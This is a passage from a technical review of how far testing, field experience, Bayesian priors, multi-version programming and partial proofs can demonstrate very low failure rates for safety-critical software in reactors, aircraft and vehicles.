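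Past and future sequences only have to come from the same distribution. Ladkin argues that exactly the sequences in the logs would have to occur again, which is stricter than the statistics require. A random sample never contains every input that could come later, and the 5,000 demands at Sizewell B did not either. The client would still have difficulty showing that the distribution is the same, because the logs record what other users happened to do.

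Bishop and Povyakalo's formula also works for hours of operation. If only 1% of the logged hours came from applications like the client's, then in the formula's worst case only those 10⁶ hours count. They support a bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is enough for SIL 1 but not for SIL 3.

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the client would have to document that:

- the trials are independent and have a constant probability of failure;
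- the compiled program, on its actual hardware, is deterministic, and nothing left over from earlier runs affects its results;
- every run starts from the same defined state, or the client has identified and excluded every run that does not;
- the inputs in the logs have the same distribution as the inputs in the new application;
- the logs include every failure, even those that other failures hid;
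- no unnoticed feature of the environment, such as a GPS signal, affected the results.

The requirement to record every failure may be especially hard to meet for a widely used product, because users who restart a frozen computer may not report the failure. The requirement for a defined starting state can exclude even software that works correctly. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel leaves some memory uncleared at start-up so that it can use the contents to generate random numbers.

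Rejecting all evidence from past use would also be a mistake. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes a company whose industrial sensors have not had a software failure in decades. The company designed them before IEC 61508 existed, so under the standard it would have to rewrite the software before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. That would replace software that has a long record of reliability with new software that has almost none. The case for relying on past use is stronger here than for the operating system, because a sensor that measures one quantity has far fewer kinds of input.

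### The dispute over random software failures

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the approach in most cases. They argue that software does not corrode or wear out, so engineers cannot treat its failures like random hardware failures. The statistics assume that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, and Daniels and Tudor consider this assumption unwarranted for most software. They give several examples:

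- A program counts its runs in a 16-bit counter. It works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero.
- A program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.
- A million copies of a program run for an hour each. This does not show that one copy can run for two hours, let alone for years.

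The standard answer is Littlewood's point that the randomness lies in the inputs. In a 2015 exchange on the same mailing list, Tudor had agreed that the environment is almost certainly random but denied that software itself has a reliability. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to call it "the reliability of software in its environment" instead. This part of the dispute is largely about words, because a pfd always refers to a program and an operational profile together.

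The journal that published Daniels and Tudor's paper printed two replies in the same year. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) argue that Daniels and Tudor confuse misuse of the statistics with flaws in the model and with a lack of evidence. Ladkin answers their examples one by one, arguing that they break the conditions for using the model.

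The leap-year example is a sampling mistake, because four years of ordinary running do not include a 29 February. Testers who ran 4,603 tests on simulated dates drawn at random from the whole calendar would have about a 96% chance of including a 29 February and finding the fault. The example also shows a limit of the pfd, which does not measure whether copies fail at the same time. This program fails on about one demand in 1,461 on average, which would meet a threshold of 10⁻³, yet every copy in the world would fail on the same day.

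In the counter example, Ladkin replies that the runs are not independent trials unless testers reset the software before each one. This is correct, but testers must reset it only when its users would. If they reset it before each test and the plant then runs it for years without a reset, they will never find the fault.

A bound from testing may not be valid if the software runs for longer in service than it did in the tests. Ladkin considers a million trials on one copy equivalent to one trial on each of a million copies. That is true for systems that reset between demands, but a program that runs continuously can become more likely to fail the longer it runs. For example, a 16-bit counter that increases once a minute returns to zero after about 45 days, and no number of one-hour runs would reveal a failure this caused. Testers of such software also need runs as long as those in service.

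The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple software interlock that stores no data. Littlewood and Strigini accept that it does not suit all software, but defend it for reactor protection, where demands may be a year apart. They add that more general models exist for software that stores data. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers cannot simply look up the required hours in Annex D's table. The client with the operating system would not qualify even by that table, which gives 4.6 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 3 at 99% confidence, enough to show the lowest failure rate in the SIL 3 range.

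Daniels and Tudor propose relying on mathematical proof and careful development instead. They point out that, in nearly 30 years, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, but a less precise one. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems achieved the required failure rate, and that they did so because they followed the standard. They would also have to show that the next aircraft's software will resemble its predecessors, a condition the operating system's client has to meet too.

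## Why can testing not demonstrate the lowest failure rates?

Even a test that meets all of these conditions can be too short to support a very low threshold. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, set out the arithmetic in 1993 for a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the usual limit for aircraft. A system that only just meets it runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure:

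| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies, according to Butler and Finelli.

A single failure is also weak evidence. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish such a system from one that fails ten times as often. A test that stops at the first failure and has a producer's risk of 5% has a consumer's risk of about 60%. Waiting for three failures reduces the consumer's risk to about 1% but takes 342 years on 10,000 copies. A failure-free test at 95% confidence takes just as long because it needs a total of 3 × 10¹⁰ hours. For the usual limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the failure-free test would still take 34 years.

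### Running the tests faster

Testers can shorten the wait if they can run a test in less time than the software takes to receive an input in service. To meet the requirement at ten inputs a second, a flight control program may fail on only one input in about 3.6 × 10¹⁴. Butler and Finelli give the expected time to the first failure as

R · K · t / P

where R is the time one test takes, K is the number of inputs per hour, t is the length of the flight and P is the allowed probability of failure. If the tests run at the speed of real use, R is 1/K, the two cancel, and the answer is 10¹⁰ hours for any system. The table shows the effect of keeping each test at a tenth of a second while inputs become rarer.

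| Inputs in service | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| Ten a second | 1.1 million years |
| One a minute | 1,900 years |
| One an hour | 32 years |
| One a day | 1.3 years |
| One a month | 16 days |

Reactor protection systems benefit from this because their demands may be a year apart, while a simulated demand takes about a minute. But a developer cannot choose how often inputs arrive, and flight controls need at least ten a second. Butler and Finelli add that the lower rows are optimistic, because software that receives few inputs usually does more work on each one and the tester also has to check every answer.

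Computers have become much faster since 1993. If one pass through a flight control program took a microsecond, 10,000 processor cores could make 3.6 × 10¹⁴ passes in ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but point out that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle limit confidence in the result.

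Doubts about how well the simulator matches real flight are severe at such low failure rates. If the software might fail in situations that the simulator omits or misrepresents, a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour requires those situations to arise less than once in 10¹⁰ flight hours. Flight records are too short to show that. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the total for the Airbus A320 series as over 62 million flights. At two hours each, that is about 1.2 × 10⁸ hours, an eightieth of the 10¹⁰ hours that the simulation is meant to cover.

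### Extrapolating from the faults already removed

A reliability growth model might avoid the long test, because it predicts the failure rate of a corrected program instead of measuring it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.077% as programmers removed six faults. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these probabilities:

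ln(p) = 0.2358 − 1.415 · i

Here p is the failure probability per input and i is the number of the fault. Each correction divides the failure probability by about four. On this line, programmers have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight control target. Before they remove the last one, the program fails on about one input in 10¹⁴, so testers running ten inputs a second would need about 340,000 years to find it. Finding all 23 would take about 450,000 years, compared with 1.1 million years for the direct test.

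The saving is small because testers can remove a fault only after it has caused a failure, and the program is already close to its target by the time they look for the last fault. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's assumption that the line would hold down to the target is generous, because it extends six data points across eleven orders of magnitude and the improvement had already slowed. Between the third and sixth values, each correction divided the failure probability by only about 1.5. At that pace, programmers would have to remove about 65 more faults, and the last of these would take more than 750,000 years to find.

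Testing can take too long even for a slow system that testers can run quickly. For a program that receives one input a minute and must meet 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the same line predicts 17 faults. Finding the last one would take 42 years with tests running a thousand times faster than real use.

### Diminishing returns in debugging

Littlewood and Strigini found a milder form of the same problem in the test record of a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at several points during debugging.

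| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. If this relationship continued, making the program another ten times more reliable would take about 80 times as much testing.

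According to Littlewood and Strigini, faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so programmers remove them first. The remaining faults, like the rarest ones in Adams's IBM data, take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. A better statistical model cannot solve this problem, because testers have too little information about such rare failures.

Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because the next correction is as likely to make the program worse as better.

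### An even chance of lasting as long again

Suppose the program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and the assessor wants to know how long it will continue to do so. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian inference, using a uniform prior to represent an assessor who knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand. The probability of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

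This is the continuous version of the formula that Littlewood and Wright used for demands. When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 hours is 9%, and another million, 0.1%. An assessor who wants an even chance of 10⁹ hours without a failure would first have to watch the program run for 10⁹ failure-free hours. For a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, the formula gives 10¹⁰ hours of failure-free operation, the same as Butler and Finelli's average time to failure.

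Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that treating every failure rate as equally likely is unrealistic, because it gives a great deal of weight to very unreliable programs. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program had an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the assessor already believed the chance was 46% before the test, so the test added only four percentage points. In another, the assessor started at 49.9%. In both, nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief, which would need its own evidence.

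### Why several versions do not solve the problem

Engineers protect hardware against breakdowns by running several copies and taking a majority vote. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer.

Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input a second, the system would have about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour. About five weeks of testing without a failure could support the one-in-a-million figure for each version. But if the versions do not fail independently, the chance of the system failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

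Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began, and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, about a tenth as many inputs would have caused more than one version to fail.

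Several programmers made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one overlooked a case in which three points lie on a straight line. Shared training does not explain the result, because the common faults Knight and Leveson examined all affected versions from both universities. They caution that the result comes from a single application. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

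Theory also gives a reason to expect this result. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) define an input's difficulty as the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. They proved that versions by randomly chosen programmers fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the chance that two versions fail together exceeds what independence would imply by the variance of the difficulty.

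Suppose 1% of inputs are hard enough that one version in ten fails on them, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they do so on one in 10,000. This can happen even if the programmers never talked to each other or read the same books, because a failure by one version is a sign that the input was hard.

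AI makes it easier to write extra versions of a program, but their failures are not independent either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

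Voting still reduced failures about threefold, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been about 0.3, more than a thousand times lower than for single programs.

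Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and a vote among five achieved 44%. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values. This is worrying for safety-critical systems because testers rarely see the most dangerous situations these systems face.

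Butler and Finelli's main objection is that even if some future set of versions did fail independently, nobody could confirm it. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, independence would imply about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joint failures (of at least two versions) per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁵, a year of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300. To rule out joint failures at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineer would have to test for billions of hours, just as for a single program. Experiments can therefore refute independence for fairly unreliable programs but cannot establish it for extremely reliable ones.

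### How far the conclusion reaches

These arguments show that testing a program before release, without examining how it works, cannot demonstrate that it almost never fails. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) reaches the same conclusion and proposes designing systems so that engineers can prove them correct. Very small programs are an exception. If a program stores no data and has few enough possible inputs, like the one in Ashmore's example, testers can try them all.

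Software may be extremely reliable even if testing cannot demonstrate it. A program with no faults and one that fails on average once every 100,000 hours will usually both pass a 1,000-hour test. Littlewood and Strigini claim that developers who had achieved a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

Even a long service record may not be enough to demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. If none of the A320's 62 million flights had ended in a catastrophe caused by software, and the software had never changed, the 95% upper bound on the probability of such a catastrophe would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, which is still about 50 times as high.

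Experience in service can nevertheless build confidence in stages. Rushby and colleagues point out that a regulator who certifies a new aircraft needs enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the type's whole lifetime of perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. The first stage is the difficult one, because flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights. After 1,000 flights without a failure, an assessor with no prior knowledge would have only even odds that the next 1,000 would also be free of failure. The regulator therefore has to start with considerable confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, based on how the developer built and checked it.

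*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar approach for automated vehicles and notes the statistical argument that road testing alone cannot show that such vehicles are reliable enough. With staged release, the first passengers face a risk that nobody has yet been able to bound tightly.

Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their own argument in 2011 and found that its basic message still held. Some requirements had become stricter in the meantime. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B. (These figures presumably include the backup systems, since Sizewell B's software-based system had to reach only 10⁻³.)

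Littlewood and Strigini also said that they had set no fixed limit on what anyone can claim for software, although others had cited them for one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing. The test planned for Hinkley Point C would support a claim slightly below 10⁻⁴, and testing could support a lower figure for a simple system that is quick to test. They also disagreed with people who used their argument to defend aviation's practice of certifying software without estimating its failure rate. An estimate that shows too little ground for confidence, they argued, is useful to the people who have to decide.

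When the evidence falls short of the threshold, they see three honest options. The developer can keep the system out of service, the regulator can allow it while acknowledging that confidence in it is limited, or the regulator can set a looser threshold, at least for the first years of use. They regard the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk, and think engineers should not hide it by claiming more than their tests can show.

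## What evidence besides testing can support a lower bound?

Before testing a program, assessors usually know who wrote it and how, which parts have passed a proof or a detailed review, and how earlier products performed. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a test of practical length adds little to what an assessor already believes about very low failure rates. A claim that the failure rate is far below 10⁻⁴ must therefore rest mainly on this other evidence, which is hard to turn into a number without claiming too much.

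Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, write that there is no scientific basis for deriving a particular failure rate from the development methods that a standard requires. They think the methods can instead support the claim that the program has no dangerous faults, since they are meant to prevent faults. Nobody can be certain that the claim is true, but an assessor may have good reason to think it probable.

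A claim that software probably has no faults is useful for systems with long lifetimes. If a system will face 10,000 demands, being 90% sure that it never fails requires a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 10⁻⁵. A 90% probability that it has no faults gives at least the same assurance for any number of demands. The claim also holds for any new use with the same range of demands and required responses, whereas a measured pfd applies only to one operational profile.

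### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Bayesian inference needs a prior, which normally assigns a probability to every possible pfd. Nobody has evidence for that much detail. An assessor might have good grounds for being 80% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻³, but not for choosing one exact prior over all the others that agree with this statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statements the assessor can defend. The idea goes back to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues.

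Suppose the target is a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, and the assessor can defend a 90% belief that the program has no dangerous faults. The method then has four steps:

1. Write down the belief. There is a 90% probability that the pfd is zero, and the assessor says nothing about where the other 10% lies.
2. Consider every prior that agrees with this. The 10% could lie at a pfd of 0.5, at 10⁻⁷ or anywhere else.
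3. Find the prior that leaves the least confidence after the tests. If the 10% lay at 0.5, a dozen successful tests would practically rule it out. If it lay at 10⁻⁷, the program would meet the target anyway. The worst place is just above 10⁻⁴, where the program misses the target but is as hard as possible to catch.
4. Update that prior with the test results.

If θ is the belief that the program has no faults and p is the target, the confidence after n tests without a failure is at least

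θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

A program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 9% chance of passing 24,000 tests. Passing them therefore reduces the weight of the 10% doubt to 0.9%, while the weight of a fault-free program stays at 90%. Confidence that the program has no faults rises to 99%.

A belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and a confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the tests have to multiply the odds by 11 to raise the first to the second.

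| Belief that the program has no faults | Factor the tests must supply | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 891 | 67,900 |
| 50% | 99 | 46,000 |
| 75% | 33 | 35,000 |
| 90% | 11 | 24,000 |
| 95% | 5.2 | 16,500 |
| 99% | 1 | None |

The classical test takes 46,050 demands, so an assessor with a belief of 50% needs practically as many tests, and one with a weaker belief needs more than the classical test. But unlike the classical 99%, the Bayesian 99% is the assessor's confidence in this particular program.

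Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ but has no view on whether it is any lower. In the worst case, the 90% lies exactly at 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% just above it. Successful tests are almost equally likely at either value, so the confidence stays at 90% however many tests succeed. Testing helps only if the assessor can justify some belief that the pfd is well below the target, and a belief that it is zero helps most.

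### From one period of use to the next

A regulator may care less about the pfd itself than about whether the system will get through its next period of use. Strigini and Povyakalo derived the worst case for this question. If the program has passed s demands, the probability that it will pass the next t is

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ˢ⁺ᵗ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ˢ)

Here q is the pfd that the program has if it is faulty. If q were close to 1, the first few demands would have exposed the fault, and if q were close to zero, the fault would do no harm in future. The worst value lies in between. For a belief of 50% and equal past and future periods of 1,000 demands, it is about 9 × 10⁻⁴. A program with that pfd has a 41% chance of surviving the first 1,000 demands.

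The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of future to past use. The table shows the lowest probability that the software runs through the next period without a failure. For comparison, the second column gives the result for an assessor who has a uniform prior and gives no probability to the software being fault-free.

| Next period compared with all use so far | Uniform prior | 50% belief in no faults | 90% belief in no faults |
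|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as long | 91% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Half as long | 67% | 89% | 98.4% |
| Equally long | 50% | 83% | 97.4% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | 60% | 93% |

Suppose a car maker releasing a braking system in stages is 90% sure that it has no dangerous faults, and a fleet of constant size has used it for a year without a failure. The chance of a second safe year is at least 97.4%. After two safe years, the chance of a third is at least 98.4%, and after ten, the chance of an eleventh is at least 99.6%. If the maker instead doubles the total use with every stage, the lower bound for the next stage stays at 97.4% however many stages go well, because each stage involves as much use as all the earlier ones combined.

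Going from 1,000 test flights to 10⁸ flights in service takes about 17 doublings. The 2.6% risks for each stage cannot be summed, because each assumes a different worst-case value of q. With a 90% belief that there are no faults, the chance of a failure across all the stages, judged before the first one, is at most 10%.

Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a 90% probability of no faults would by itself satisfy the aviation requirement that catastrophic failures not be expected during the life of an aircraft type. But the public would hardly accept the remaining 10% chance of faults if those faults caused a failure on one flight in a hundred. A modest amount of testing nearly rules this out, because software that bad would have only about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 test flights without failure. The early flights then need far weaker evidence than the 10⁻⁹ requirement suggests, and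 later flights can rely on the record of the early ones, provided that nobody changes the software.

### When one failure undoes the claim

These results all assume that no failure has occurred. A single failure shows that the program has a fault, so the belief θ drops to zero. Only the part of the prior that the assessor left unspecified remains, and in the worst case the pfd there is close to 1.

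Salako and Muhammad derived the worst-case probability of surviving future demands after any number of failures. They found two situations in which no later run of successes can restore the claim.

In the first case, the assessor divided the possible pfds into only two ranges, for example below and above 10⁻⁴. The worst prior puts all the lower range's probability at exactly zero and all the upper range's probability near 1. One failure rules out a pfd of zero, which leaves only a pfd near 1, however absurd that is for a program that has since passed a million demands. The guaranteed probability of future success is therefore zero. To avoid this, the assessor needs a third range in between, with evidence that the program may be very reliable without being perfect.

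In the second case, the assessor has such a middle range, but its upper end is too high. Suppose the range runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and the goal is a 99% chance of passing the next 46 demands. The worst prior puts all of the range's probability at 10⁻³. Later successes rule out values above 10⁻³ but cannot move that probability any lower, so the guarantee never exceeds 95.5%. To reach 99%, the range must end at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ or below.

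The effect can be very large over long periods. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, an assessor is 90% sure that the program has no faults and puts nearly all of the remaining 10% on failure probabilities below 10⁻⁵ per demand. After one failure and a very long run of successes, the guaranteed chance of no failures in the next 10,000 demands approaches 90.5%. If the assessor can only support a limit of 10⁻³, that chance never exceeds 0.005%.

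They also compared the method with the prediction rule for continuing a test after a repair, which used a uniform prior. They kept only three facts from that prior: a one in a million chance that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, about a one in ten thousand chance that it is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and near certainty that it is above 10⁻⁴. They then calculated how many demands the assessor would need for a 99% chance that the software passes the next 46.

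| Failures so far | Full uniform prior | Worst prior that agrees on the three facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Few assessors would be so pessimistic about software they intend to license, but the comparison isolates the effect of the prior's smooth shape, for which nobody has evidence. If testing produces no failures, that shape alone reduces the number of tests required by about nine tenths.

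Strigini and Povyakalo regard the method's fragility as an advantage. When a product with a reputation for flawless design fails, its owners normally take it out of service, then either repair it, which makes it a new product with a new prior, or show that the design did not cause the failure. This matches practice in the nuclear industry, but it makes the claim depend heavily on classifying one event correctly. In the American test of 10,000 demands, for example, a claim based on fault-freeness would have depended entirely on the decision to attribute the one unexplained failure to the test equipment.

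### A second channel that may be perfect

Protection systems often have two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. At Sizewell B, one is a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code and the other is a much simpler hard-wired system. Engineers would like to multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, but the experiments with multiple versions showed that they can't. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a different product that is valid.

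Channel A is complex and certain to contain faults, so the assessor estimates its pfd from tests. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, which means that it will never have a dangerous failure. The assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. If A works or B is perfect, the system works.
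2. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Suppose, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
5. Whether B is imperfect is the same for every demand, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities can be multiplied:

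system pfd ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

Multiplying two pfds is invalid at step 5 because a failure by A suggests that the demand is difficult, which makes B more likely to fail too. Nobody knows how to measure this effect for a particular system. Imperfection does not depend on the demand, since a channel with a single obscure fault is imperfect whether the demand is easy or hard.

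A safety system can have two channels, A and B, and fail only when both do. If A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻³ and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it could fail on some demand, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. With a uniform prior, about 1,000 failure-free tests give A an average pfd of 10⁻³. Reaching an average of 10⁻⁵ by testing alone would take about 100,000. The evidence that B is perfect would come mainly from formal proof and exhaustive analysis. If B fails a test, it is imperfect and the developer has to replace it.

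The multiplication is valid for the true values of the two probabilities, but the assessor has only beliefs about them, and these may be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood an emergency, the assessor has reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby handle this with a separate probability C for mistakes that affect both channels, and assume that any such mistake always makes the system fail:

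system pfd ≤ C + (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With this value, the example above gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better channels would hardly help, because even if both probabilities were 10⁻⁴, making their product 10⁻⁸, the system's pfd would be about 10⁻⁵. The argument therefore cannot support the 10⁻⁹ required of the protection system for the proposed British reactor unless somebody can defend a much smaller C.

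An incident in 2005 shows why C is hard to reduce. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, while others still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. Both had faults, and the one in use could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to discard that unit's signal unless both control computers had failed. The mistake was in the requirements for rating a computer's health, so a second program that met the same requirements would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a simple monitor should check safety conditions for the whole system, such as how much fuel is in each tank, instead of a component's detailed requirements.

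Another problem is that their formula uses averages, but the release rule needs an upper bound. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, give an upper bound without assuming that the assessor's beliefs are independent. The assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the two doubts. Someone who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The method puts no limit on the pfd in the remaining 15%. Because the doubts add, a 99% bound would require about 99.5% confidence in each claim.

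In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood adapt the argument to control software that must finish its calculations before a deadline. Engineers measure how often channel A is late and use mathematical analysis to show that the simpler channel B is never late. If A missed one deadline in 1,000 hours and B had a 1% chance of being imperfect, both would miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours. In *Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues adapt the argument to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning that it fails extremely rarely if at all.

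The weak point in this argument is the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly verified software, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A second channel also increases the risk of unnecessary shutdowns, because either channel can shut the plant down when nothing is wrong.

### Proving most inputs and sampling the rest

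Proof can also support a bound for a single program, even if it covers only some of the inputs. Suppose a proof shows that the program works correctly on all inputs except a region that makes up a share w of real use. The program can fail only inside that region, so its failure probability is w times the failure probability there. If w is already below the threshold τ, no tests are necessary. Otherwise, the tester draws inputs only from the region and needs, at 95% confidence and with no failures,

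3w / τ

runs. This is the usual 3/τ multiplied by w. For a threshold of 10⁻⁹ per run:

| Share of real use that the proof leaves open | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| All of it | 3 billion |
| One in a thousand | 3 million |
| One in a million | 3,000 |

Ray and Thakkar give this calculation for DiSE, an open-source tool they released in 2026. DiSE starts with a small random sample of runs and records which branches of the program they take. It then divides the inputs along the program's branch conditions and uses a solver, software that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether every input in a region must follow the same path to the same result. If so, the region needs no further sampling, and the tool calculates its exact share of real use. If not, the tool either divides the region further or samples from it, choosing whichever step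 should reduce the uncertainty most for the computing time. The bounds are valid no matter when the tool stops, which makes them slightly wider than the table assumes.

The figure of 3,000 runs was calculated, and the experiments were on a much less demanding scale. One experiment used the tool to determine whether the rate of a rare event was above or below a limit. The tool needed about 520 runs however close the rate was to the limit, while plain sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000 runs in the closest cases. For events more frequent than about one in a hundred, plain sampling was more efficient.

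The tool handles a narrow class of programs:

- The program must be deterministic and take whole numbers from a finite range as its inputs.
- The property it checks must have a yes or no answer.
- The solver can settle conditions built from addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. Regions that depend on bit operations or more complex arithmetic stay open, and the tool can only sample them.
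- Each input must vary independently of the others, with a known probability distribution.

Ray and Thakkar began with 601 programs from a public verification benchmark. They excluded 158 that used features such as pointers or decimal numbers, 86 that had no variable input, 84 that crashed during the analysis and 147 that ran out of time. The tool found the exact failure rate for 59 of the remaining 126. Flight control software, which uses decimal numbers and stores data between cycles, would fall outside this class of programs.

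The last condition in the list, that the tester knows the operational profile exactly, is the most demanding one for a safety case. If the open region made up one input in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the bound would be ten times too low. A tester who claims the saving in the table therefore has to justify a share of one in a million, which is as hard to observe as a rare failure. The threshold in the table is also per run, so a program that receives ten inputs a second has to fail on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁴ of them to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. With w at one in a million, demonstrating this takes about 110 million runs, which is feasible for a fast program, but only if the solver really has settled the rest of the inputs.

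### What a new version inherits

Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, found that even very high reliability in a developer's earlier products raises confidence in a new one only modestly. The relevant sample size is the number of products, and a company usually has a lot of experience with a few products rather than some experience with many.

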